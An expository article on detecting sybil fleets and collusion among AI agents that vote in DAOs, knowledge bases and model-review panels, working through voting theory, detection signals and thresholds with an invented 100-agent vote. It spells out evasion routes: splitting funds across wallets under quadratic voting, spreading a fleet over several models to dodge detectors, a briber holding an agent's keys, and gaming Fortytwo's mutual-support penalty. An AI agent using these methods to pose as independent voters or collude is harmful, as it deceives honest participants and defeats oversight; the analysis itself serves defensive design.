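# Detecting collusion in votes among AI agents without penalising honest ones

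## Agent votes, sybils and collusion

Collusion detection in agent voting tries to identify AI agents that act jointly when the rules expect them to act separately. An AI agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop, planning a step, carrying it out with software tools, observing the result and continuing. Such agents already vote on spending, rules and the contents of shared knowledge bases. Because an extra agent costs very little to run, one person can run dozens and present each as a separate voter. People who run a single agent each can also agree in private to vote as a bloc. Defenders look for signs of joint action, then reduce the weight of those agents' votes or discard them. However, honest agents show many of the same signs, since they may run the same model, read the same documents or campaign openly for the same cause.

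### Where agents vote

The clearest live cases come from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) describes these as bodies that make collective decisions by voting on a blockchain, where programs enforce the rules. Voting power often depends on how many tokens a member holds, and members can lend that power to a delegate.

Event Horizon runs a pool of such borrowed voting power for Arbitrum, Optimism, Uniswap and four other DAOs. When one of these DAOs posts a proposal, Event Horizon copies it, lets its users' agents vote on the copy, and then casts the pool's entire voting power for the winning option. A user gets an agent by minting a digital token, and each agent has one vote in the pool. The agents vote automatically unless their users step in, according to Event Horizon's *Technical specifications*. In *AI Delegation on Arbitrum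 DAO*, the developer Blockful announced that its own agents had voted in ENS DAO and that it planned five more for Arbitrum, each with a different "bias prompt" to steer its choices.

Other work on DAOs does not involve live votes. *DAO-AI* (2025) presents a research system that simulates how a DAO reaches decisions, and *QOC DAO* (2025) proposes a staged plan whose last stage hands every decision to AI agents, with no human review. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), no current DAO limits the share of voting power that AI agents may hold, even though an analysis of more than 370 proposals at Compound and Uniswap found that as few as three to five voters could decide most votes.

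Creating extra identities gives someone more votes when each identity gets one vote, as in Event Horizon's pool. Many systems for reviewing knowledge use a similar rule. Where each token carries one vote, splitting a holding among many agents gains nothing.

Shared knowledge bases for agents are newer. In June 2026, Stack Overflow launched a beta of an exchange where agents contribute, vote on and verify programming knowledge, and humans approve what is published (Stack Overflow, 2026). Mozilla.ai has opened *cq exchange*, a hosted store where agents share what they have learned, confirm entries that proved correct and mark others as wrong. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) describes a more elaborate scheme in which agents discuss an entry and then vote on it, and votes from agents with better track records count for more. The scheme is still a proposal, though Johnson has tested the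 voting rules in simulation and released part of the code.

Reputation systems work like a continuous vote. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain, and its contracts have been live on Ethereum since January 2026. *AgentValve* (2026) describes its three registries, which hold identities, feedback that agents leave about each other, and requests to have work independently checked. Submitting feedback costs a median of five and a half cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on two other chains. At these prices, a controller can afford to submit enough feedback to give an agent a good reputation or a rival a bad one.

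Panels of model reviewers apply the same idea to single answers. In *Fortytwo* (2025), models compare one another's answers in pairs, and the system combines the comparisons into a ranking that gives more weight to models with a good reputation. The design also requires participants to stake computing work, as a defence against anyone entering the panel many times.

### Principals, fleets and sybils

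Every agent acts for a principal, which *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines as the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts and who ultimately answers for what it does. A fleet is a set of agents under one controller. Running a fleet is not wrong in itself. Blockful, for example, says openly that it builds and runs its delegates, so a DAO can take that into account when deciding how much power to lend them.

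A sybil is one of several identities that a single controller runs and presents as independent participants. Reid and colleagues describe the effect of a sybil attack as "manufacturing the appearance of diversity", which correctly identifies what is wrong with it. The controller of 30 sybils may hold a sincere opinion, but presents it as 30 independent opinions.

Language models have made it easier for one operator to pose as many people. UBC News' *AI swarms could hijack democracy* describes how a single operator can now deploy thousands of personas that write in convincingly different voices, although Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist quoted in the article, still considered full-scale swarms theoretical. Punishment is also less effective against software than against people. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, point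 out that a developer can copy an agent, alter it slightly or restart it with almost no effort, and so escape the old version's record.

Collusion is an agreement among participants, against the rules or purpose of the vote, to act together for their own advantage. Some broader definitions, including those of Reid and colleagues and Idowu and colleagues, also cover tacit collusion, in which parties coordinate only by watching each other's moves. That makes sense in markets, where matching a rival's price can hurt customers even if the rivals never communicate. In a vote, however, it would include an honest agent that reads another agent's published reasons, finds them good and votes the same way. The narrower definition, which requires an actual agreement, therefore seems better for voting.

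### Four ways to get the same ballots

In a hypothetical vote, 100 agents decide on a proposal by simple majority. Thirty of them belong to a hidden fleet, and all 30 vote for the proposal. Another 40 are honest agents that each have their own principal but happen to run on the same base model (the trained language model underneath the agent). The remaining 30 are also honest.

| Group | For | Against |
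|---|---|---|
| Hidden fleet (30) | 30 | 0 |
| Honest agents on one base model (40) | 12 | 28 |
| Other honest agents (30) | 17 | 13 |
| Honest agents together (70) | 29 | 41 |
| All agents (100) | 59 | 41 |

The honest voters reject the proposal 41 to 29, but the fleet's 30 votes make it pass 59 to 41. An observer who has only the ballots sees just that final split, and at least four different histories could explain the fleet's votes.

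In a hidden fleet, one controller makes a decision and 30 agents repeat it. The breach is the false claim that 30 principals took part. It is not strictly collusion, because an agreement takes at least two parties. In a secret pact, 30 real principals, each with a right to vote, secretly promise each other a share of the money that the proposal would release. An open coalition also rests on an agreement among 30 principals, but they announce it and the rules allow it, as a parliament allows party whips. Correlated honest agents have 30 separate principals and no agreement. Their votes match because the same model read the same proposal, or because the evidence supported that vote.

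How the 30 votes should count depends on which history is true. The fleet should get one vote at most, while the coalition should get all 30. A pact is harder to judge because its members could each have voted for the proposal without any deal. One can argue for voiding their votes, or for punishing the deal and letting the votes stand.

There is also disagreement about how much weight to give the votes of honest agents whose judgments are correlated. Johnson argues that agents on the same underlying model are not independent samples, because their assessments are correlated draws from one distribution. Forty of them therefore provide less information than 40 unrelated reviewers would. That is a good reason to give the group less weight when the vote is on whether a knowledge base entry is correct, but a much weaker one when the vote is on how to spend common money, because each principal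 has a stake in the outcome whichever model its agent runs.

Real votes do not fit neatly into these cases. In September 2024 the Arbitrum DAO lent Event Horizon's pool 7,000,000 ARB, its own token, for one year to give people with few tokens a say. The pool then moved to AI voting. In May 2025 L2BEAT, another delegate in the DAO, asked members to decide whether to approve the change and how much power to leave with the pool, which by then ranked 19th among all delegates. In the debate on Sinkas's *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, the delegate SEEDGov noted that the pool now reported 187 active agents, although only 18 individuals had voted through it in December, and asked "who is controlling these agents".

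Parts of this story fit three of the four cases. The pool is a declared bloc, because Event Horizon publishes its winner-takes-all rule. Its members may well be correlated honest agents, since they all share the same model weights and document store and differ only in the personality and memories that each user supplies. Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative* names "lack of differentiation" as one of the greatest limitations of agent voting. SEEDGov was in effect asking whether some of the 187 were a hidden fleet.

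In the pool's own ballot on the matter, 189 of 218 votes (87 per cent) went to cutting the pool's power to 100,000 ARB. The tally does not show why the votes agreed. The 189 users may have held the same view, or one model may have given much the same answer for most of them. Event Horizon had also publicly backed the cut, so an operator steering its agents would have produced the same tally.

The DAO adopted the cut without having to find out who controlled the agents. According to an update in the thread on the *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power*, the return of 6,900,000 ARB to the treasury began soon afterwards. Many delegates who explained their votes objected that the pool had changed its purpose without asking, which was true whoever controlled the agents. Limiting how much power one bloc can hold does not require judging whether its members are honest. The DAO could do this because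 it had lent the power, an option that is not available where each agent votes in its own right.

### Signs, thresholds and flags

Defenders who try to single out joint action need a coordination criterion. It consists of a measurable sign of joint action, a threshold for how strong that sign must be, and a consequence for agents that cross the threshold. A flag means that a detector has classified an agent or group as meeting the criterion.

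*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of the ERC-8004 registries, identified reviewer accounts that got their money from the same source and removed their feedback. Many of the rated agents then had no feedback left. Setting a threshold for shared funding takes judgement, because two accounts with a common funder may belong to one person, but they may also belong to unrelated customers of a large currency exchange, which sends money to thousands of people.

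The consequences that Idowu and colleagues list range widely in severity. They include lower trust scores, the loss of tools or communication channels, and several grades of exclusion. The mildest grade limits an agent to low-value dealings under closer scrutiny, and the most severe is a permanent ban. Evidence that justifies a second look may be far too weak to justify a ban, so it makes sense to choose the consequence before setting the threshold for it.

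Three figures describe how well a detector performs. Suppose a detector flags 38 agents in the invented vote, of which 24 belong to the fleet and 14 are honest. Its detection rate, the share of colluding or sybil agents that it flags, is 24 of 30, or 80 per cent. Its false-positive rate, the share of honest agents that it flags, is 14 of 70, or 20 per cent. Its precision, the share of flagged agents that are colluding or sybil, is 24 of 38, or about 63 per cent.

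People easily confuse the false-positive rate with precision. Someone who runs an honest agent cares about the false-positive rate, which is the chance that the agent will be wrongly flagged. An administrator deciding whether to act on a flag needs to know the precision, which is the share of flagged agents that are sybils. Precision depends on how common sybils are. If only 5 of the 100 agents had been sybils, a detector with the same two rates would have flagged about 4 sybils and 19 honest agents, so fewer than one flag in five would have been correct.

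These figures don't show whether the outcome matches what the honest majority wanted. If administrators exclude only the 24 fleet agents, the proposal fails by 41 to 35. If they also exclude the 14 honest agents, and all 14 had voted against, it passes by 35 to 27, which is the result the fleet wanted. Wrongly excluding seven honest agents who voted against would have been enough. Such errors are plausible because 28 of the 41 votes against come from agents on a single base model, and a detector that treats a shared model combined with a shared vote as a sign of collusion will flag them quickly. A controller could evade the same test by spreading the fleet over several models.

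### What it means to leave an honest agent undisturbed

An honest agent is undisturbed if its vote counts in full, nobody delays or investigates it, and it does not have to change its behaviour to look independent. A low false-positive rate is not enough to ensure this, since honest agents can lose out without being flagged.

Two rules in Johnson's proposal can penalise honest agents. The first holds newcomers at the minimum voting weight until they have built up a history, which slows down a controller with new sybils but also reduces an honest newcomer's vote. The second raises an agent's reputation when it votes with the final decision and lowers it when it votes against. If the second rule is applied to the invented vote, with every agent starting from Johnson's neutral score of one half and each outcome counting as one observation, the 30 fleet agents rise to two thirds because the proposal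 passed. The 41 honest agents that opposed it drop to one third, so they enter the next vote with less influence than the agents that beat them by fraud.

Delaying an agent's vote can harm it as much as excluding it. Ballots close on a fixed date, and an agent that investigators clear a week after that date has already lost its vote on that proposal.

The harm to honest agents is hardest to see when they change their behaviour to avoid being flagged. Idowu and colleagues warn that punishing all coordination too harshly makes agents overly cautious, so they give up legitimate cooperation that would have helped everyone. The owner of one of the 40 agents on the shared model might switch to a worse model to stand out from the group, or stay out of a coalition it was entitled to join. Neither choice produces a flag, so the false-positive rate stays at zero even though the detector has harmed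 honest agents.

By contrast, commit-reveal voting, which Johnson's design uses, applies the same steps to every voter, including the 40 agents on one model. Each agent first submits a sealed vote and opens it only after all the votes are in, so nobody can copy an early ballot.

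## What voting theory guarantees when identities are cheap

If a voting rule treated every agent alike, as commit-reveal voting does, and still made sybils harmless, nobody would need to flag anyone, so no honest agent would be penalised. Voting theorists have worked out fairly exactly how much protection equal-treatment rules can give against sybils.

### Why ballots alone cannot count principals

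The term "sybil attack" comes from John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002). Douceur considered a network whose members know each other only through messages, and asked how one member could tell that two others were distinct. One option is to test their resources, for example with a puzzle that takes most of a computer's capacity to solve in time. But a participant with 30 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass such a test for 30 identities. Members also have to take the test simultaneously, or a single machine can take it repeatedly for different identities. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to vouch for identities, sybil attacks remain possible except under unrealistic assumptions. The problem is worse with AI agents, since a controller can rent computing power by the hour.

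Voting theorists study the same problem under the name "false-name manipulation". They accept that a participant can vote many times and look for rules under which doing so brings no benefit. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) also draws this link between the two problems.

Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, established exactly which rules achieve this. A rule satisfies participation if no voter ever gains by staying away, and it is false-name-proof if no voter ever gains by casting additional votes. A rule with both properties is anonymity-proof. It is neutral if it treats all the options alike. Every neutral, anonymity-proof rule works in the following way:

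- With some fixed probability, it picks an option at random and ignores the votes.
- Otherwise it draws two options at random. If there is at least one vote and every vote prefers the same option of the two, that option wins. If the votes disagree, a fair coin decides between the two.

The proof is short when there are only two options. Let P(x, y) be the probability that a proposal passes with x votes for it and y against. Participation requires that another vote in favour never lowers this probability, so P(x+2, y) ≥ P(x+1, y). False-name-proofness requires that a supporter who has voted once gains nothing from voting again, so P(x+2, y) ≤ P(x+1, y). Together, these conditions make P(x, y) the same for every x ≥ 1, and the same argument works for votes against. So in the invented vote of 100 agents, P(59, 41) equals P(1, 1), which is one half by neutrality.

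The rule stops the fleet, but it also discards nearly everything the honest voters wanted to express. As Conitzer and Yokoo point out, even a vote of 100 to 1 ends in a coin toss. More options make things worse. If ten options are on the ballot and every agent ranks the same one first, that option still wins at most one time in five, because it can win only if it is in the pair that the rule draws.

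Removing the randomness does not help. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) proves that no deterministic neutral rule has both properties, even under a weaker definition of false-name-proofness than Conitzer's. Giving up neutrality helps, though not much at first. The same paper cites a result by Fioravanti and Massó for votes that settle several yes-or-no items separately. If the rule must also treat the items alike, discourage insincere votes and leave every outcome possible, only two rules qualify. One adopts an item if any voter supports it, and the other only if all do. Under the second rule, 30 sybils voting for a proposal achieve no more than one would, but a single sybil voting against it can block it.

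### Charging for extra votes

These results assume that an extra vote is free. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) drops that assumption for votes between two options. It assumes that winning is worth 1 to every voter and that each vote after the first costs c. The best false-name-proof rule then chooses the leading option with probability ½ + c × (its lead in votes), capped at 1. A second vote raises the probability of winning by at most c, which is what the vote costs, so casting it brings no profit. Near-ties are rare in large electorates, so the probability that this rule picks the majority's choice approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

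How much this helps depends on what an identity costs compared with what the vote is worth. Suppose the fleet's controller counts as one ordinary supporter, so the hypothetical vote stands at 41 to 30 against the proposal. A lead of 11 makes rejection certain only if c is at least 1/22. If winning is worth $10,000 to each principal, that means every extra vote would have to cost about $455. The median price of submitting feedback about an agent on Ethereum is five and a half cents. If an extra vote cost that much, the proposal would fail with a probability of 50.006 per cent.

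Charging is also much less effective against pacts, because members can share the cost. Wagman and Conitzer give the example of a tie at two votes each, where an extra vote costs c = 0.15. Neither supporter of the first option gains by buying a vote alone. If both agree to buy one, their probability of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and each is better off by 0.15 after paying. They also found the best rule that withstands such deals, but with c = 0.1 and each voter favouring a given option with a probability between one third and two thirds, it picks the wrong side at least 40 per cent of the time in very large electorates.

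### Quadratic voting and the price of a wallet

DAO designers have mostly worried about large holders rather than fleets. One popular remedy is quadratic voting, in which a wallet with w tokens casts √w votes, so 10,000 tokens give 100 votes. Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl proved that quadratic pricing has attractive efficiency properties, but their proof relies on each participant having a single verified identity.

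*Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) examines voting on a blockchain, where anyone can open more wallets. Its model includes fees because defenders of quadratic voting had argued that they would make splitting a holding across wallets unattractive. An attacker has A tokens left after paying a one-off set-up cost. Each wallet then costs c tokens, which covers the fees for moving tokens into it and voting from it.

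Because the square-root curve flattens as a wallet fills, the attacker does best by dividing the tokens equally. With n wallets, each holds A/n − c tokens after fees, and together they cast

n√(A/n − c) = √(nA − n²c) votes.

The expression under the root on the right is largest at n = A/(2c), where it equals A²/(4c). The best split therefore gives A/(2√c) votes.

Suppose an attacker has a budget of A = 10,000 tokens and each wallet carries a fee of c = 0.01 tokens. The attacker opens 500,000 wallets, spending half the budget on fees. Each wallet keeps 0.01 tokens, worth 0.1 votes, which gives the attacker 50,000 votes in total. The same budget in a single wallet would give 100 votes. Doubling the budget doubles the attacker's total to 100,000 votes, while an honest holder who doubles the tokens in a single wallet goes from 100 votes to 141.

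Higher fees make the attacker's votes grow more slowly, but the growth follows the same pattern. If each wallet cost a whole token, a hundred times as much, the attacker would still get 5,000 votes. If the DAO kept the original fee but required every wallet to hold at least one token, the attacker would get about 9,900.

Bennett and colleagues prove a more general version. Suppose a wallet of some size m casts f(m) votes, where f(m) is positive. A holder can fill as many wallets of that size as the budget allows, and each one adds another f(m) votes. Voting power therefore grows at least in proportion to the budget under any rule based only on wallet balances, and a constant fee per wallet does not prevent this. One vote per agent is an extreme case, where a controller's votes equal the budget divided by the cost of an agent. A fee that rose with each additional wallet could in principle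 stop the splitting, but to charge it a DAO would have to know which wallets share an owner.

Quadratic voting most disadvantages honest holders who keep their tokens in one wallet. It reduces their voting power in full, while an attacker who spreads tokens across many wallets avoids the reduction. These honest holders therefore lose influence relative to the attacker, even though no detector flags them.

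To see how much money this could involve, Bennett and colleagues replayed the ten most recent completed proposals, as of April 2026, in each of five DAOs. For each proposal, they totalled the votes all participants would have had under quadratic voting and calculated what an attacker would have to spend to match that total. They compared this with the cost of matching the same voters under one vote per token.

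| DAO | Cost with one vote per token | Cost with quadratic voting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | 1,472 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | 1,820 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | 1,172 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | 3,006 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | 4,039 |

The ratios compare costs, not how many extra votes splitting yields. On Uniswap, the same $74,900 in a single wallet would give 1/259 of the votes needed, so splitting multiplies the attacker's votes by about 259. The rest of the saving arises because quadratic voting reduces the honest holders' vote total, so the attacker needs fewer votes to match it.

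These figures assume that honest holders keep their historical balances, that nobody turns out to stop the attack, that set-up costs nothing, and that transaction fees stay at their level on the day the proposal was created. Bennett and colleagues accept that a visible attack might bring out more defenders. The assumption about fees is a strong one, because by the model's own formula a 259-fold gain on Uniswap implies roughly 134,000 wallets, each of which has to receive tokens and then vote, and so much traffic could push fees up. Even if costs rose many times over, though, the attack would still be cheap compared with $302.6 million.

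A DAO could also easily notice 134,000 new wallets with equal balances. Throwing out their votes might well defeat the attack, but the DAO would then be relying on detection, with its risks to honest voters.

Bennett and colleagues suggest pairing quadratic voting with a second chamber that counts one vote per token, so that a proposal must pass both. The attacker on Uniswap would then face the full cost of winning the second chamber. But large holders would also regain a veto over every proposal, the power that quadratic voting was meant to reduce.

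### Raising the bar for change

A more promising approach gives special standing to the status quo, meaning whatever stays in force if no proposal passes. *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) takes this approach and requires two properties. Safety means that sybils cannot force a change that most honest voters reject. Liveness means that honest voters can still make a change when the sybils oppose it.

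Suppose sybils cast a share σ of all votes. In the worst case for safety, they all support the proposal. Honest voters cast the remaining 1 − σ, and half of that is (1 − σ)/2. To be sure that more than half of the honest voters agree, the proposal needs more than

σ + (1 − σ)/2 = ½ + σ/2

of all the votes. In the worst case for liveness, the sybils all vote against. Even if every honest voter supports the proposal, it receives only 1 − σ of the votes. That clears the threshold only if 1 − σ is greater than ½ + σ/2, which means that σ has to be below one third.

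In the invented vote, σ is 30 per cent, so the threshold is 65 per cent. The proposal gets 59 votes and fails, as the honest majority wanted. Nobody flags, questions or excludes any agent, and the 40 agents on one base model keep all 40 votes.

The 65-vote threshold makes change harder. If the 30 sybils opposed a proposal instead, more than 65 of the 70 honest agents, or about 93 per cent, would have to support it. A proposal that 60 of them favoured would fail.

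| Sybils' share of votes | Threshold among all votes | Honest support needed if sybils vote against |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 55% | 61% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 93% |
| One third | 67% | Impossible |

Conitzer's theorem does not rule this out, because the threshold is not neutral and safety is a weaker requirement than false-name-proofness. A controller can still gain by running sybils, since enough of them can block a proposal that most honest voters want, but they cannot pass one that most honest voters reject. This suits a treasury, where a wrongly approved payment may be impossible to recover. It works less well for a shared knowledge base if useful corrections have to wait for near-unanimity.

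Once sybils cast at least a third of the votes, no rule based only on ballots can preserve liveness without giving up safety. With 66 honest agents and 34 sybils, a vote of 66 to 34 in favour could mean that every honest agent supported the proposal and every sybil opposed it. It could also mean that the sybils and 32 honest agents supported it, while the other 34 honest agents, a majority of them, opposed it. The ballots are identical in both cases, so the rule must give the same result. Rejecting the proposal fails on liveness in the first case, and passing it fails on safety in the second.

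Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, turned this argument into a general proof and extended it to cases where some honest voters do not vote. Let σ be the share of the whole electorate that is sybils, and μ the share that is honest voters who do not vote. Safety now means respecting the majority of all honest voters, including those who do not vote. A voting rule can have both properties only if 3σ + 2μ is below 1.

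Their rule adds imaginary votes for the status quo. Suppose that 10 of 100 registered agents are sybils and that 30 honest agents do not vote. The rule adds 40 votes against the proposal, so the proposal needs more than 55 of the 70 real votes to pass. Even if all 10 sybils vote in favour, it passes only if at least 46 of the 90 honest agents also vote in favour, which is a majority. If the sybils vote against, the 60 honest agents who vote can still pass it by 60 to 50.

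The condition is hard to meet because more than half of the electorate has to vote even when there are no sybils. According to Bennett and colleagues, a typical DAO vote attracts only about 5 per cent of circulating tokens, and the guarantee would not hold if turnout among agents were similar. Meir and colleagues give a weaker condition, 3σ + μ < 1, for when the absentees are a random sample of honest voters. Equivalently, sybils must cast less than a third of the votes actually cast. Agents that vote by default, like those in Event Horizon's pool, may also abstain much less than people do.

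Estimating σ is harder. If the DAO in the invented vote assumed that 10 per cent of the votes came from sybils, it would set the threshold at 55 per cent and the fleet would win. If it assumed 30 per cent when there were no sybils, it would block every change with between 50 and 65 per cent support. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon propose sampling voters at random, checking whether each is genuine, and adding a safety margin to the estimate. In a large electorate with 20 per cent sybils, a perfectly accurate check of 100 voters has a standard error of 4 percentage points. A margin of two standard errors would raise the threshold from 60 to 64 per cent.

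Checking a sample is a form of detection, but its errors harm individuals far less. The detector in the earlier example had a detection rate of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 20 per cent, and it flagged 38 of the 100 agents. Someone who knows both rates can calculate the share of sybils as (0.38 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20), which is 30 per cent. A detector that is much too inaccurate to justify excluding anyone may therefore be accurate enough to set a threshold for everyone. Its error rates are hard to know, however, because a controller can change how its agents behave and so make previously measured rates wrong.

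The threshold can also guard against pacts, provided that σ includes sold votes as well as votes from a single controller. The calculation is the same whether 30 votes come from one controller or from 30 principals who have sold them. However, checking identities would not reveal sold votes, so whoever sets the threshold has to guess how many to allow for.

### Proof of personhood

One way to keep σ small is to tie each vote to a human being. Proof-of-personhood systems try to issue at most one credential per person. Bennett and colleagues name three: Worldcoin scans people's bodies, BrightID examines who vouches for whom, and Gitcoin Passport collects evidence from a person's other accounts. In an agent vote, a principal could attach such a credential to one agent, so a controller with 30 agents but one credential would get one vote.

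Older methods of limiting identities work poorly for agents. Conitzer and Yokoo describe CAPTCHAs (puzzles that people can solve and programs supposedly cannot) and limits on how many accounts can register from one internet address. A test that keeps programs out makes little sense when the voters are programs, though it could still check the principals when they register. Limits on addresses must be generous because many unrelated users often share one. Conitzer and Yokoo also warn that methods that stop bulk spam may be inadequate for voting, where even a few false names can change the result.

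Bennett and colleagues describe a conflict in personhood credentials between privacy, inclusion and resistance to attack. Scanning bodies or asking for documents intrudes on privacy. People who cannot or will not enrol lose their vote, which for them is the same harm as a false positive. Attackers can also farm credentials or buy them from people who don't value them. At $100 each, for example, 30 credentials would cost $3,000, and any proposal that released much more than that would be worth attacking. Bennett and colleagues conclude that personhood checks restore the effect of quadratic voting only where credentials cost more to obtain than an attacker could gain from the vote.

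Biometric scans also cannot verify an agent's principal if it is a company or another DAO. Limiting the vote to people's agents excludes these organisations, but admitting companies may let someone gain extra votes by cheaply registering several.

Credentials that ruled out every false identity would still not stop voters from colluding. Optimism, a blockchain network, has rewarded useful projects through votes by selected "badgeholders", who cannot divide their allocation among several wallets. In *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025) considered two such voters under quadratic voting, each with T tokens and a different favoured project. If they vote separately, each gives their own project √T votes. If they agree to split their tokens equally between the two projects, each project receives 2√(T/2) votes, which is √2 times as many,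 or about 41 per cent more.

The same calculation for k voters with k projects gives a gain of √k, so thirty badgeholders with a pact could multiply their influence by about 5.5. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) calls collusion the most concerning disadvantage of quadratic voting, whether voters pay with money or with a fixed allowance. It also argues that a pact is realistic only if it leaves each member no worse off, because a selfish voter would otherwise not join. This stricter test rules out some deals that earlier analysis allowed, but the trade between two badgeholders easily passes it.

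A correlation discount, which reduces the combined weight of voters who act alike, is one possible answer to such pacts. But two badgeholders who honestly admire the same two projects would cast the same ballots as two who had made a pact.

### Ballots that nobody can prove

Secret ballots can also discourage pacts, because they keep a vote buyer from checking that the seller voted as agreed. In public voting, anyone can look up how each address voted, which allowed Bennett and colleagues to replay 50 proposals but also lets a briber make that check.

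Encrypting votes does not by itself prevent vote buying, because a seller can give the buyer the key that opens the ballot. Commit-reveal voting offers no protection either, since every voter reveals their vote at the end. In a receipt-free system, voters cannot prove how they voted even if they want to, so a buyer cannot check that they voted as agreed.

Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure (MACI), which Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed in 2019, applies this idea to blockchains. Each voter registers a key, signs votes with it and sends them encrypted to a coordinator. A voter can also send an encrypted message that replaces the key, after which votes signed with the old one do not count. A voter who sells a vote can show the briber a vote signed with the original key but cannot prove that the key was still valid. The coordinator decrypts the messages, counts the valid votes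 and publishes a cryptographic proof that the count is correct. The proof stops the coordinator from falsifying the result, but the coordinator can still read the votes and tell a briber what they were.

The protection applies only to deals that depend on proof of how someone voted. A controller needs no receipts from its own agents, because it decides how they all vote. MACI therefore relies on some other check at registration to keep sybils out. Bennett and colleagues likewise note that private forms of quadratic voting remain as open to wallet splitting as public ones. Friends who trust each other, and conspirators who all profit if the proposal passes, also have little need for receipts.

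AI agents may also weaken the protection that receipt-freeness gives against bribery. A person who sells a vote can always change their mind in the polling booth, but an agent's principal could let the briber run the agent on the briber's server from registration onward, with the only copy of its keys. The briber would then control the vote and need no proof of how it was cast.

If votes are encrypted, outsiders cannot search for agents that vote alike. This would hide a pact, but it would also protect the 40 honest agents on one model from suspicion. Some evidence would remain, such as who funded an account and when it registered or sent its messages. The coordinator could still compare the votes, but honest agents would then depend on a judgement that no outsider could check.

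Secret ballots also create a problem for delegated voting, because people who lend voting power to an agent need to see how it votes. Blockful's delegates and Event Horizon's pool both vote with other people's tokens. If their ballots were secret, the lenders could not tell whether an agent had followed its stated policy, and neither could a DAO deciding whether to take the power back, as Arbitrum did.

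## Rules that measure coordination and discount votes

When ballots are public, anyone can compare them. A defender can use the comparison to flag and exclude agents, or to apply a correlation discount to similar agents without asking why they are similar. Both approaches require choosing what to measure, and honest agents can score highly on all the common measures.

### What defenders measure

The most direct sign of coordination is a shared controller or a shared source of money. On a blockchain, a defender can trace each account back to the one that first funded it, group the accounts with a common source, and count each group as one vote or exclude it. This rule also catches honest agents that use the same exchange or whose hosting company pays the fees for all its customers.

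Recorded affiliations can serve the same purpose as a money trail. *Decentralized Society* (Ohlhaver, Weyl and Buterin, 2022) proposed non-transferable tokens that record a person's commitments, credentials and affiliations. The volunteer group Plurality Network computes a "Plurality Score", a form of quadratic voting that adjusts for what voters have in common. As a playful start, it used their workplace and their political ideology in a computer game. Under such a rule, the votes of two colleagues who vote alike count for less, even if they have never discussed the vote.

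Accounts created or votes cast close together in time are another sign of collusion. Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* describes a project on its crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods. The project had 207 donors whose wallets dated from around the same time. They gave similar amounts, and none of them supported any other project. Timing alone is weaker evidence when the voters are AI agents. Agents that check for new proposals every hour will vote within minutes of each other, and a company that launches a popular agent may create thousands of accounts in a day.

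*Fortytwo*, the system in which models rank one another's answers, similarly adjusts for turnout. It multiplies a round's influence on reputations by exp(−γ × |log(n/n̄)|), where n is the number of participants, n̄ is the historical average and γ is typically between 1 and 2. A round with twice the usual turnout therefore counts between a quarter and a half as much. This reduces the effect of a sudden influx of sybils, but it also discounts the work of every honest agent that answered an unusually popular question.

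Defenders can also look for clusters in a network that links voters with similar records. DuPont (2024), in *New Online Communities*, tried this on data from Snapshot, a platform where many DAOs hold their votes. A neural network gave voters with similar records similar lists of numbers, a clustering program grouped voters by those lists, and DuPont merged the suspected sybils. This shrank the voting network by 2 to 5 per cent, though some of the merged voters may have been separate people who agreed. DuPont warns that the results are sensitive to the choice of features and settings. Delegates who follow the same published policy would form a cluster, as would the 40 honest agents on one model in the invented vote.

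### Mutual support in Fortytwo

Mutual support is easier to express as a formula. For each pair of agents i and j, *Fortytwo* calculates

c = (rounds in which i ranked j in the top half) / (rounds in which both took part).

It compares this share with what random rankings would produce. With N participants, the top half has N/2 places. Agents cannot rank their own answers, so each of the other N − 1 answers lands in the top half with probability N/(2(N − 1)). For 35 participants, that is 51.5 per cent.

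The penalty typically begins at a threshold τ of 1.2 times the expected share, which makes τ 61.8 per cent here. Above τ, the system multiplies j's weight by exp(−λ(c − τ)), with λ usually between 10 and 20. If i ranks j in the top half in 80 per cent of rounds (c = 0.8), j keeps 16 per cent of its weight at λ = 10 and less than 3 per cent at λ = 20.

Two competent agents can easily reach that level without any agreement. Suppose each gives an answer that belongs in the top half in 90 per cent of rounds, and each correctly judges whether the other's answer belongs there 90 per cent of the time. Each then ranks the other in the top half with probability

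0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Both agents lose between 87 and 98 per cent of their weight. The pair would still just cross the threshold if both figures were 75 per cent instead of 90, but two mediocre agents, whose answers belong in the top half only half the time, would not cross it.

The baseline is wrong because random rankings would be a fair comparison only if all the answers were equally good. A defender could instead compare i's support for j with the support j gets from everyone else. If the whole panel ranks j in the top half 82 per cent of the time, it isn't suspicious for i to do the same. Agents running the same model might still stand out, because they may favour the same kind of answer. In *Fortytwo*'s tests, 17 of the nodes ran the same model.

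The formula also measures support in only one direction. Unless the system checks that j supports i in return, a hostile agent i might be able to reduce the weight of a rival j by ranking j highly in every round.

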